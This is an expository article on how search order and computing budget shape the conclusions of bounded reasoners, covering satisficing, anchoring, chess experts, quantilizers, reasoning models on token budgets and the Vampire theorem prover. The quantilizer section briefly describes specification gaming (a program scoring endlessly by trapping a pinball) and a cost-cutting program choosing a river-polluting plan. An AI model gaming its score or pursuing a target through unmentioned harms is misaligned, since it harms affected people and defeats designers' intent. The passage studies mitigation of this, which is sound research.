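# How search order and computing budget shape what bounded reasoners conclude

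## When the answer depends on how the search was done

A bounded reasoner is a system that must answer a question before it has examined everything relevant to it. Examples include a chess program playing against a clock, a theorem prover with a time limit, and a language model that writes a limited amount of text before giving its answer. People are bounded reasoners too, and the study of the subject began with them. Russell and Subramanian recount in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that the economist Herbert Simon objected that the perfectly rational actors of economic theory had unlimited time to deliberate, while real ones do not. A bounded reasoner examines some of the possible moves, proofs or lines of thought in some order, and then stops. Two reasoners with the same goals and information can therefore reach different conclusions just because one of them searched in a different order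 or for longer.

### The five parts of a search

Any search of this kind has five parts. The candidates are the things the reasoner could examine, such as plans or proofs. The search order is the sequence in which it examines them. The budget is the limit on the search, measured in seconds, proof length, words of text or another scarce resource. The stopping rule determines when the search ends, which is either when the budget runs out or sooner. The answer rule turns what the reasoner has examined into an answer, for instance by choosing the candidate that scored highest or came up most often.

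Suppose a reasoner has six candidate plans, with values A = 4, B = 7, C = 9, D = 6, E = 3 and F = 8, and learns a plan's value only by examining it. The table shows the reasoner's answers under two search orders and two ways of answering.

| Plans the budget allows | Best found, A to F | Best found, F to A | First worth at least 6, A to F | First worth at least 6, F to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (4) | F (8) | none yet | F (8) |
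| 2 | B (7) | F (8) | B (7) | F (8) |
| 3 | C (9) | F (8) | B (7) | F (8) |
| 4 or more | C (9) | C (9) | B (7) | F (8) |

If the reasoner takes the best plan it has found, alphabetical order gives B after two plans and C after three, while reverse order gives F after each of the first three plans and C after the fourth. Reverse order therefore does better with a budget of one or two plans, alphabetical order does better with three, and both give the same plan with four or more.

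A reasoner that instead takes the first plan worth at least 6, which economists call satisficing, settles on B in one order and on F in the other. Even a budget of a million plans would not change either result, because the reasoner stops after one or two plans and never examines C.

### Why the reasoner has to stop somewhere

A reasoner with six plans can examine all six, but many questions don't allow an exhaustive search. The clearest example is first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects and their relations, which includes "for all" and "there exists". A sentence in it is valid if it is true under every interpretation, and the valid sentences are exactly those that have a proof. A machine that goes through all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may search forever if none does. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing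 independently proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether a proof exists.

No one can compute a safe point at which to give up searching for a proof. Chen and Flum (2010) note in *On the complexity of Gödel's proof predicate* that the shortest proofs of valid sentences have no computable bound on their length. If they had one, a program could compute the bound for a given sentence, check the finitely many proofs up to that length, and classify the sentence as invalid if none of them proved it. That program would decide validity, which Church and Turing showed is impossible. So a prover that stops at any computable limit will miss the proofs of some valid sentences, even if faster hardware allows a higher limit.

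Some restricted parts of first-order logic are decidable, and choosing among six plans raises no problem of decidability, but time still limits the reasoner in these cases. Russell and Subramanian distinguish what is computable, meaning some program eventually produces it, from what is feasible, meaning a program on a given machine produces it when it is needed. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and lose on time. Their main example is a mail-sorting machine, which jams if it has not routed or rejected one letter before the next arrives.

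A deadline can also be softer, when the reasoner could find the best answer but doing so would take more computing than the answer is worth. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys programs built for both situations, in fields such as robot control and real-time diagnosis. A user can interrupt an anytime algorithm for an answer, and the answers are expected to improve the longer it runs.

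Until recently, the Exponential Time Hypothesis might have provided another argument. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula made of three-variable clauses, grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm. The arguments from undecidability and the mail sorter's deadline never depended on it.

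The refutation also does little to loosen computing budgets in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input a computer could hold in memory. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow pointed out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on his blog Computational Complexity, that it brings nothing new for other hard problems such as Traveling Salesman. A week later, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he predicted that no version of it would ever beat the method practical solvers already use. He also recalled that a proof that P = NP, a much stronger result that remains open, would in theory give an efficient way to find the proof of any theorem, except where the formal proof is too long.

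### When order cannot matter

Order cannot change the answer if three conditions hold together. The reasoner examines every candidate. Examining one candidate does not alter another, whether by changing its worth, removing it or bringing a new one into being. And the answer rule ignores the sequence, breaking any ties by a fixed rule, such as preferring the plan whose name comes earlier in the alphabet. The answer then depends only on the collection of candidates and their scores, and shuffling a collection does not change what is in it. (Logicians have a related notion for systems that work by successive steps, confluence, which means that the order of steps cannot change which results remain reachable.)

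These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Alphabetical and reverse search both choose C after examining four plans, even though each leaves two unexamined. A reasoner that accepted only plans worth at least 9 would also choose C in any search order, if its budget were large enough to reach it.

The requirement about ties is important because, for one class of choice rules, order can affect the result only through ties. In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) studied rules for choosing from alternatives that arrive one after another. A rule belongs to the class if cutting the list anywhere, choosing from each piece, and then choosing between the two winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. They proved that every such rule picks a top-ranked alternative and, where several tie for the top, picks either the first or the last of them. Accepting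 the first plan worth at least 6 belongs to the class (if the reasoner falls back on the last plan when none is good enough), because it gives every plan one of two grades. B, C, D and F tie at the higher grade, so the reasoner picks whichever of them comes first.

A reasoner can examine all six plans and still miss the best one. Rubinstein and Salant also describe a chooser who gives a bonus to the current favourite. If the bonus is 2, a new plan must beat the favourite by more than 2 points to replace it. In alphabetical order, B replaces A, but C, the best plan, beats B by exactly 2 points and doesn't replace it, so the answer is B. In reverse order, F comes first and no later plan replaces it, so the answer is F.

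One reason to use an order-dependent rule is that order-independence takes memory. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, modelled the chooser as a machine that reads a list item by item and tracks what it has seen using a finite number of internal states. Always picking the best alternative takes nearly as many states as there are alternatives, since the machine's state has to record which one is best so far. Accepting the first good-enough alternative takes far fewer. Salant proved that any rule that needs fewer states than picking the best depends on order. The model counts only memory states and ignores other demands, such as the effort of finding the next alternative, but it suggests that order effects will occur in well-designed reasoners as well as careless ones.

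### Five routes from the search to the conclusion

Order or budget can change a conclusion in five ways.

- Truncation: the answer depends on order because the budget ran out before the reasoner had examined everything. With a budget of three plans, the reasoner that takes the best plan found answers C in alphabetical order and F in reverse.
- First-hit acceptance: the answer depends on order because the search ends at the first acceptable candidate. This is how the reasoner that takes any plan worth at least 6 ends up with B or F.
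- Path dependence: early steps change which later steps the reasoner takes or can reach. If trying out plan B uses up money that plan C requires, C is no longer available when its turn comes.
- Selection on a flawed score: a larger search finds more candidates whose score overstates their quality. If the reasoner mistakenly scores D at 10, the best-scoring plan in alphabetical order is C after three plans and D, really worth 6, after four.
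- Self-knowledge of the order: the reasoner can prove facts about its own search, and those facts affect its decision. A reasoner that could prove it will never choose C could also prove "if I choose C, the result is worthless", since in ordinary logic an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true.

How much an agent loses when its search is cut short depends on both the search order and the time available, as a calculation in Russell and Subramanian shows. Their agent runs a fixed sequence of procedures and, when the deadline arrives, acts on the best one it has completed. The three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. Running the procedures from shortest to longest gives an expected quality of 0.25. Starting with the 7-second procedure gives only 0.21,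 because there is a 70 percent chance that the deadline will arrive before the agent finishes anything. But if the agent knew that the deadline would fall at exactly 7 seconds, starting with the longest procedure would be better, giving 0.7 rather than 0.5.

In that model, extra time never lowers the quality of the answer the agent would give if interrupted. This depends on the agent knowing the true quality of each procedure. The reasoner that scores D at 10 lacks that knowledge, and considering a fourth plan makes its answer worse.

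### Why the influence is hidden

A reasoner that reports "B" may have run out of budget after examining two of the six plans. It may instead have had budget for all six but accepted the first that was good enough, or it may have examined all six while favouring the plan it already held. Reported answers do not normally include the search order or budget, so the recipient cannot tell whether the reasoner rejected C in favour of B or never considered it.

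The order in which options are listed can be worth money. Salant cites an internal American Airlines study from 1981, in which travel agents booked the first flight on their computer screen 53 percent of the time, and a flight somewhere on the first screen almost 92 percent of the time. American owned the dominant reservation system, and United owned the second largest. Smaller airlines alleged that both were manipulating the order of the flights, and the US government eventually regulated the display. The percentages alone do not show how much a flight's position mattered, since a helpful system would list good flights first. In either case, travellers received a ticket without seeing the list it was chosen from.

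In the airline case, an investigator could at least see the order on the screen. Often the list is what Rubinstein and Salant call virtual, meaning that the alternatives come to mind in an order no outsider sees. An investigator can still learn about the search by having the reasoner repeat it. Suppose the six plans come up in a new random order each time. A reasoner that takes the best of the first three answers C 50 percent of the time, F 30 percent, B 15 percent and D 5 percent. One that accepts the first plan worth at least 6, with no limit on its budget, gives each of those four answers 25 percent of the time. Either reasoner could have produced any single one of these answers, but an investigator could probably tell them apart after a few dozen runs.

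An observer can sometimes recover part of the search order from a reasoner's choices. Yildiz's *List-rationalizable choice* (2016) considers a chooser who follows a fixed list "unobserved by outsiders", comparing each alternative with the winner so far. The alphabetical reasoner with its bonus of 2 picks D when offered only D and F. When offered A, D and F, it picks F, because A beats D and then loses to F. By Yildiz's results, an observer who sees both choices can infer that F comes after D on the hidden list. This inference assumes that the reasoner works through pairs in this way, and it requires choices from several overlapping sets of options, so one answer to one question gives an observer much less evidence about the order.

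## Accepting a good-enough plan and deciding when to stop

Herbert Simon proposed satisficing, or accepting the first option that is good enough, as an alternative to perfectly rational choice. He formed the word from "satisfy" and "suffice". Schut and Wooldridge recount in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (2002) that he replaced "economic man" with an "administrative man", who has only the information and computing power that real organisms have.

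A satisficer's choice depends on the order of the options, but deleting an option the satisficer did not pick never changes the choice. Rubinstein and Salant set out this property as a test of consistency, and some order-dependent rules fail it. For example, a shopper who stops as soon as the next item is worse than the current one chooses 5 from the list 5, 3, 9, but chooses 9 if someone removes the 3.

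### How people search

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested whether people satisfice by asking students to choose among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money. Each amount was written out in words as a chain of three or seven additions and subtractions. The students had no time limit and were paid the amounts they chose in two randomly drawn rounds. They missed the largest amount in almost 38 percent of 657 choices and gave up an average of $3.12 per round. The failure rate was 7 percent with 10 of the shorter chains and 65 percent with 40 of the longer ones.

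The students might have looked at every option but made mistakes in the arithmetic. To separate this from incomplete search, Caplin and colleagues ran another version with 76 students, in which each round paid whatever the student had selected at a random moment within two minutes. Since the students didn't know when that moment would come, they had a reason to keep their current favourite selected, so their clicks left a record of the search. For 68 of them, the selections rose in value far more consistently than random clicking would produce, as expected if they worked out one sum at a time.

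Most of these students kept searching while their favourite so far was below a certain value and stopped once it was above. This rule matched about 86 percent of their decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple, and 78 percent when they were complicated. The researchers estimated the thresholds from the same decisions, so these figures somewhat overstate how well the rule fits. A rule of searching for a fixed time did much worse, because students who found a large amount right away stopped quickly. About half the students searched from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they were less likely to find the best option when it was lower down.

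Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked people's eyes as they chose between items under time pressure. They found that people were good at picking the best of the items they had seen, but looked at some regions of the display more often than others, which biased their choices.

### When a familiar solution blocks a better one

Searching longer may not help if the first acceptable idea affects where the reasoner looks next. In *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet studied this by showing strong chess players a position they could win with either a famous five-move checkmate that all good players learn or a less familiar three-move one. They asked the players to find the shortest win and gave them unlimited time.

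Every player saw the famous checkmate first and then looked for something shorter. Bilalić and his co-authors report that the three-move win was found by all six grandmasters, three of the six international masters, two of the eleven masters and none of the eleven candidate masters. The researchers then moved one bishop so that the famous checkmate no longer worked, and everyone who had missed the shorter win found it. Judging by how weaker players did on this second position, having the famous checkmate available lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations of chess skill, roughly the gap between a candidate master and an average club player. The groups were small, but a further experiment gave similar results with different positions and the more natural instruction to find the best move.

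The players who failed said they were still searching, so they were not simply satisficing. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet's *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* tracked the eyes of further candidate masters and found that they kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar checkmate while the players believed they were looking for alternatives. This path dependence may explain the failures, and a player who kept searching in the same way could spend a larger budget on the same few squares. But Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts avoided it and their attention gradually moved elsewhere.

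### Search order as an unstated preference

Suppose a satisficer searches in a fixed order, and a maximiser ranks every acceptable plan above every unacceptable one and ranks the acceptable plans by their place in that order, earliest first. The two will make the same choice whenever at least one acceptable plan is available. An observer who saw only these choices could therefore mistake the search order for a preference. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, make the general point that someone who searches incompletely may choose an option because they don't know of a better one.

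Search order matters most when the threshold leaves out something people care about. Suppose a program must cut a chemical plant's costs by 10 percent. Of 1,000 possible plans, 100 meet the target, and 5 of those discharge waste into a river, which the target doesn't mention. If the program examines the plans in random order and accepts the first that meets the target, it has a 5 percent chance of choosing one that pollutes the river. If it starts with the plans that have the fewest steps, and discharging waste takes fewer steps than treating it, the program will choose a polluting plan every time. If it starts with the plans that past managers used most often, it may never choose one. Only the search order differs between these cases, and a faster computer would not change the results.

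The designer may never have thought of the order as a choice. People also fall into habitual orders. In a survey, Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine that they were editing a law journal with room for one more article and had time to read only three of seven arbitrarily numbered candidates. About 79 percent would have read paper 1 and only 14 percent paper 5, so an author's chances would have depended heavily on a meaningless number.

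### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a form of satisficing that limits this kind of harm. Her quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, such as the top tenth when q = 0.1.

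The guarantee holds because the quantilizer can raise the probability of any action by only a limited factor. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards actions from the bottom of the ranking until only a fraction q of the probability is left, then divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they sum to 1. Therefore, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, as Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*

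Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected harm from using the quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from choosing an action at random from the base distribution. This bound holds even if the designer does not know what the harms are. A maximiser offers no such guarantee, because it always chooses the top-scoring action, however rare that action is in the base distribution.

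Suppose that, in the chemical plant example, the base distribution gives all 1,000 plans the same probability and the quantilizer draws from the 100 that save the most. If those 100 include all five polluting plans, the chance of polluting the river rises from 0.5 percent to 5 percent, a tenfold increase, which is the most the bound allows. If the plan that saves the most is one of those five, a maximiser is certain to pollute.

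A satisficer can get the same protection by drawing plans at random from the base distribution until one falls in the top tenth. Its choice then has the same probabilities as the quantilizer's, and it needs ten draws on average. The designer still has to choose the base distribution, which takes the place of the search order. If past managers polluted the river once in 100,000 decisions, a base distribution that copied them would keep the risk to at most 1 in 10,000. One that favoured short plans might give pollution a probability of 10 percent, and the bound would then be 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. Copying people very accurately can cause a different problem, because if the model is nearly certain what a person would do, the top tenth of its distribution may contain little besides that one action.

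A common objection to satisficing is that building a maximiser may itself be a good-enough plan. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely build one if doing so is rare under the base distribution, but acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer makes any single choice at most 10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, but if it chooses each of ten steps separately, the whole sequence can become up to 10^10 times as likely.

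Carey shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much good the score leaves out, since a quantilizer may discard actions with large unmeasured benefits. He tested the idea on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In the pinball task, a program could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, quantilizers achieved more of what the designer wanted than programs trained to maximise the score. But they clearly beat plain imitation of human players only at making a one-legged robot hop. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

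### What one more computation is worth

A satisficer can set its threshold so low that it settles for a poor plan, or so high that it spends more effort searching than the improvement is worth. Caplin and colleagues derive the best threshold for a task like the one in their experiment. A student who already has an option worth u dollars should work out another if the expected improvement is worth more than the effort. The values in the experiment followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about $4, so the expected improvement is close to 4e^(−u/4) dollars. The best threshold is about $8.30 if the student values the effort of working out a sum at 50 cents, and about $11 if the student values it at 25 cents.

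The best threshold does not depend on the number of options, because working out another sum offers the same expected improvement in a list of ten as in a list of forty. But with simple sums and no time limit, the students' threshold was about $10 when there were ten options and about $16 when there were forty. According to the formula, both thresholds could be optimal only if working out a sum cost about 32 cents in the short list and about 7 cents in the long one. The students seem to have used a rule of thumb rather than the best stopping rule.

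Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to computation in general in 1991. Their agent, as Schut and Wooldridge describe it, must decide at every moment whether to deliberate or act. The value of a computation is the expected worth of the action the agent would choose afterwards, minus the expected worth of the action it would choose now, minus whatever it loses by computing. Suppose plan A is worth 7, and plan B is equally likely to be worth 2 or 10. Without further thought the agent should choose A, since B is worth 6 on average. If it works out B's value, half the time it will find that B is worth 10 and gain 3 by switching, and otherwise it will keep A. The expected gain is 1.5, so the agent should do the computation if it would lose less than that by computing.

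Judging computations one at a time can make an agent stop too early. Suppose option A is worth 7, and option B is worth 12 if it passes two independent tests, each with a 50 percent chance, and nothing otherwise. After passing one test, B is worth 6 on average, still less than A, so neither test alone could change the decision, and an agent that looks only one step ahead will run neither. But B has a 25 percent chance of passing both, which would gain the agent 5, so the two tests together raise the expected payoff by 1.25. If each test reduces the payoff by 0.3, and the agent runs the second only when B passes the first, the expected reduction is 0.45, leaving an expected net gain of 0.8.

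In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Nicholas Hay and colleagues treat the choice of computations as a sequential decision problem. An agent that solves it optimally will, on average, compute no more than the value of perfect information would justify. But there may be no fixed number of steps after which it must stop. If simulations keep alternating between favouring one plan and another, the agent may remain as undecided as when it began, and one more simulation will be as worthwhile as the first.

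### The cost of deciding what to compute

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. Suppose an agent could run any one of 20 analyses, the best of which is worth 1.5, and estimating the value of each one takes effort worth 0.1. Estimating all 20 would take effort worth 2, which is more than the best analysis is worth. The agent could first consider whether the estimates are worth making, but that also takes effort, and the same problem arises at every further level.

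The economist Barton Lipman studied this regress in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991). He modelled a person who is unsure what to do, how to decide what to do, how to decide how to decide, and so on. He showed that, under certain assumptions, further levels eventually add nothing, so a single choice problem can represent the whole hierarchy. A theorist can use this result to describe the person, but someone working through the levels one by one could still run out of time.

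In practice, a system has to follow a fixed rule at some level without calculating whether the rule is worth following. In the approach Russell and Subramanian call bounded optimality, the designer looks for the program that performs best on a given machine, so the program need not reason about its own reasoning. The fixed rule still determines which computations come first, so even the best possible program for a machine can have order effects.

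### Anchoring as a reasonable price

Some psychologists argue that people's order effects have a similar justification. In anchoring, a person's estimate stays too close to the number they started from. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues, in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018), explain this as a sensible decision to stop adjusting early. Suppose a first guess is off by 32 and each adjustment halves the error. The penalty is 1 point for each unit of remaining error plus 3 points for each adjustment. The total is 14 points after two adjustments, 13 after three and 14 after four, so it is best to stop after three, with an estimate still off by 4 in the direction of the first guess. If the penalty for error is four times as large, it is best to make five adjustments, which leaves an error of only 1.

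The theory predicts that anchoring should increase as the penalty for taking time rises and decrease as the penalty for errors rises, and Lieder and colleagues confirmed both predictions in experiments. Such tests are important because a theorist who is free to choose the penalties could make almost any bias look optimal. It is harder to explain why people start from a number they know to be irrelevant. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people's estimates of the percentage of United Nations members that are African depended on the number a wheel of fortune had just shown them. Defenders of the theory can reply that a person has to start somewhere, and that a number already in mind takes no effort to retrieve.

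The chess experiments are harder to fit into this account. The players had unlimited time, but those who missed the shorter win typically gave up after eight or nine seconds of looking for it. Experts also underestimated how often the familiar solution keeps players from finding the shorter one. When Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to twelve other experts, they predicted that 59 percent of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but none did. Trusting familiar solutions may still help a player over a lifetime of chess. That would justify the habit in general, but a player who relies on it cannot tell which positions are the exceptions.

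### Reasoning models on a shared budget

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering also have to divide limited effort. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven of them mathematics exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each model received all the questions and their point values at once, with a single budget of tokens (words or pieces of words) for the whole exam. It could skip questions or answer them in any order.

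The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared, with a correlation of 0.68 between a question's place in the exam and its place in the model's work. They put less effort into later questions, and the drop was larger in longer exams. The number of points a question was worth made almost no difference. In the 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40 percent of the questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, one of the two stronger models, did so on 23 percent.

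Working in order does no harm if the early questions are the best use of the budget. To check whether they were, Fan and colleagues had each model attempt every question separately with a large budget, then calculated how many points per token it could earn on each. In ten-question exams with random point values and the easiest questions first, the models' choices matched the questions with the most points per token no better than chance. The models used about a third of their tokens on questions they had failed even with the large budget.

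Scores dropped most when the hardest questions came first and were worth the least. The two DeepSeek-V4 models then scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower, on average, than when the same questions came in the opposite order. Most of the smaller models lost little or nothing. The researchers also compared working through an exam on one shared budget with solving each question separately on an equal part of that budget. With the shared budget, the models scored slightly higher on average in five-question exams, but all seven scored lower in 20-question exams, by an average of 5 percentage points. Part of that gap may come from the distraction of seeing many questions at once.

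Telling the models to plan their token use raised the five smaller models' coverage of the 20-question exams from 40 to 54 percent, but they still worked largely in the order presented rather than favouring the questions worth more points. The prompt stated the budget at the start but gave no running count of tokens used, so the models may have had trouble tracking how much was left. That could explain why they ran out before the end, but not why they ignored the point values, which were printed beside each question. The study did not test the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may divide a budget better.

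## Theorem provers and program verifiers

The language models tested on mathematics exams mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared. Theorem provers use explicit rules to select what to work on next, so researchers can change the search order and measure the effect on the results.

An automatic theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof that a conjecture follows from given assumptions. Vampire, one of the strongest, proved more problems than any other system in every division of a recent world championship, according to *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025).

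### The given-clause loop

Vampire works by contradiction, as Kovács and Voronkov (2013) explain in *First-Order Theorem Proving and VAMPIRE*. It assumes that the conjecture is false, rewrites everything as clauses (statements of the form "this or that or the other"), and looks for a contradiction. To prove that Socrates is mortal, it might start with four clauses:

1. x is not Greek, or x is human.
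2. x is not human, or x is mortal.
3. Socrates is Greek.
4. Socrates is not mortal.

The prover keeps its clauses in two sets, a passive set for those it has not yet selected and an active set for those it has. All four start out passive. In each round, the prover selects one passive clause, called the given clause, and makes it active. It then draws every conclusion it can by combining the given clause with the other active clauses, and adds these conclusions to the passive set.

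The simplest selection rules are to take the oldest clause or the lightest, which has the fewest symbols. The table applies each rule separately, breaking ties by age and omitting a real prover's simplifying steps. The arrows show the contradiction and the new conclusions that the prover selects in a later round.

| Round | Lightest first | Oldest first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Socrates is Greek | Greeks are human |
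| 2 | Socrates is not mortal | Humans are mortal → Greeks are mortal |
| 3 | Greeks are human → Socrates is human | Socrates is Greek → Socrates is human |
| 4 | Socrates is human | Socrates is not mortal → Socrates is not human |
| 5 | Humans are mortal → Socrates is mortal | Greeks are mortal |
| 6 | Socrates is mortal → contradiction | Socrates is human |
| 7 | | Socrates is not human → contradiction |

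Both rules find a proof, though not the same one. With a budget of six rounds, however, only the lightest-first prover succeeds.

Light clauses are attractive because the contradiction itself is the lightest clause, with no symbols. But a prover that always selects the lightest clause can take a long time to reach a longer one that it needs. Suppose the input says that 0 is a number (two symbols) and that the successor of any number is a number (five symbols). From these the prover can derive that 1 is a number, that 2 is a number and so on, with each conclusion one symbol longer than the last. Suppose a third input clause has 20 symbols and would complete the proof once selected. The prover reaches it in round 20 if it selects by weight alone, after 17 useless conclusions about numbers, but in round 3 if it alternates between the oldest clause and the lightest.

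Most provers therefore mix the two rules. As *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) describes, they keep one queue sorted by age and another sorted by weight, and alternate between them in a fixed ratio. With a ratio of 1 to 10, a prover selects one clause by age for every ten it selects by weight.

The choice matters more as the search goes on, because each given clause can combine with all the earlier ones. After 1,000 rounds, the prover has considered about 500,000 pairs. *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (2021) describes the passive set as growing roughly quadratically, so a prover never processes most of the clauses it derives. Even for an easy textbook theorem about groups, an example from Kovács and Voronkov, Vampire used 203 formulas to find a proof that needed 26 of them.

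### Why a complete prover can still fail

Vampire's basic method is complete: if the conjecture follows from the assumptions, the method can derive a contradiction. The search is certain to find that contradiction if it is fair, meaning that it eventually carries out every possible inference among the clauses it keeps. Regularly selecting the oldest clause helps ensure fairness, since every clause that stays in the passive set eventually becomes the oldest.

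If a fair search reaches a contradiction, it has proved the conjecture. If it runs out of inferences without reaching one, the conjecture does not follow. In that case the search may also go on forever, as any proof search in first-order logic may. A prover that hits its time limit may be in such an endless search or may not yet have reached an existing proof, so Kovács and Voronkov say that the result must then be "unknown".

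*Adaptive Saturation-Based Reasoning* (Riazanov and Voronkov, 2001) states that provers with a fixed time limit can do much better with algorithms other than the ordinary complete ones. Vampire, for instance, can discard very long clauses. If it later runs out of inferences, it has to report "unknown" rather than "does not follow", because the discarded clauses might have led to a proof.

### How much depends on luck

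A prover that makes no random choices gives the same result every time, but the result can depend on arbitrary details, such as the order in which the user typed the assumptions. An experiment with Vampire randomised such details to measure their influence. It shuffled the assumptions, the parts of each clause, and the order in which new clauses joined the passive set. It also chose between age and weight at random, with odds of 1 to 10. Vampire attempted each first-order problem in TPTP, a standard library of test problems, at least ten times, with a limit of about 15 seconds per attempt.

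Vampire solved 8,720 problems on every attempt and another 965 on some attempts but not others, so about one in ten of the problems it ever solved depended on luck. In one pass through the library, it solved 9,319 problems on average, with a standard deviation of about 12. A developer who adds a feature and sees Vampire solve ten more problems may therefore just have been lucky. A second attempt at each problem, with new random choices, would solve 137 more on average.

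More powerful techniques can make a prover less predictable. Vampire's AVATAR component splits clauses into parts and passes some of the reasoning to a separate solver. Turning it off cut the number of problems that depended on luck from 965 to 448. But Vampire always solved 661 problems with AVATAR that it never solved without it, and the reverse was true of only 135. Another technique, which looks ahead before choosing which part of a clause to work on, raised the average number of problems solved to 9,512. With it, 1,382 problems depended on luck, and the number that Vampire solved every time fell slightly, to 8,672.

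### When the time limit changes the search

In the examples so far, the budget only determines where the search stops. With Vampire's limited resource strategy, it also affects which clauses the prover keeps during the search.

Under the limited resource strategy, Vampire estimates which passive clauses it will not reach before the deadline and discards them. Deriving, simplifying and storing a passive clause takes time, and much of that time is wasted if the deadline arrives before the prover selects the clause. According to *New Implementation Framework for Saturation-Based Reasoning* (2008), the strategy is meant to minimise this waste.

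Suppose the limit is 20 seconds, and after 5 seconds Vampire has selected 1,000 clauses. At that pace it will select another 3,000, so if there are 50,000 passive clauses, it can discard all but the 3,000 or so at the front of the queue. A 65-second limit would leave time to select another 12,000, so Vampire would keep a clause in 10,000th place that it would discard under the 20-second limit.

Kovács and Voronkov report that if Vampire can prove a problem in 10 seconds with no time limit, it can usually also prove it with a limit of 9 seconds. In some cases, Vampire has found a proof under a limit of less than 5 percent of the time it needs without one. For example, a proof that takes 100 seconds with no limit might take less than 5 seconds if the limit is set to 5 seconds at the start.

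This is path dependence, and the time budget helps determine the path. A search with a 100-second limit can diverge early from one with a 5-second limit because the two discard different clauses. The longer search can keep a clause that the proof needs, but it can also spend so much time on useless clauses that it misses a proof the shorter search would have found. A user who wants to know what Vampire can prove in 5 seconds therefore has to run it with a 5-second limit.

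The same time limit can also allow different amounts of work on different days, because other programs running on the same computer slow the prover down. Vampire can limit the number of processor instructions instead, and Bártek and colleagues note that such limits tend to be more stable across machines.

### Many short attempts instead of one long one

If success depends so much on search order, trying several orders can be better than persisting with one. Bártek and colleagues recommend running Vampire with a schedule, which tries many strategies (sets of options) for a short time each and stops at the first proof. They advise against running a single strategy because it probably won't suit the problem. This first-hit acceptance does no harm here, because any proof of the conjecture establishes it.

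In *A Higher-Order Vampire*, Bhayat and Suda (2024) built a schedule for higher-order logic, in which statements can be about properties and functions as well as objects. They sampled strategies at random and tuned the promising ones, which took about two weeks on 60 processor cores and produced 1,158 strategies. They then built the schedule, at each step adding the stretch of running time that would solve the most new problems per second.

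For example, suppose strategy X solves 100 problems in its first second and 10 more in the next nine seconds. Strategy Y solves 60 problems in its first second, including 30 that X has already solved. After running X for one second, the schedule should switch to Y, which would solve 30 new problems in the next second, while X would solve about one. The final schedule used 278 strategies. The table compares how many of 3,914 test problems were solved by the schedule and by one of the best single strategies.

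| Time limit per problem | Single strategy | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,811 | 2,067 |
| 10 seconds | 1,949 | 2,436 |
| 30 seconds | 2,041 | 2,584 |
| 60 seconds | 2,094 | 2,642 |

The schedule solved almost as many problems in one second as the single strategy did in sixty. Bhayat and Suda built the schedule for these same problems, so the comparison favors the schedule. On 5,000 problems from another source, the new version of Vampire solved 2,425 and the old version 2,179, but the new version also used different inference rules and ran on different hardware.

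A prover can also vary its search order by restarting the same strategy with new random choices. Restarts help most when run times have a heavy tail, meaning that very long runs are rare but long enough to dominate the average. Suppose the probability that an attempt takes longer than t seconds is 1/t, for t ≥ 1. Half of all attempts then finish within 2 seconds, but the average time is infinite. If the prover gives up after 3 seconds and starts again, each attempt succeeds with probability 2/3 and lasts 1 + ln 3 ≈ 2.1 seconds on average. The expected total time is 2.1 divided by 2/3, or just over 3 seconds.

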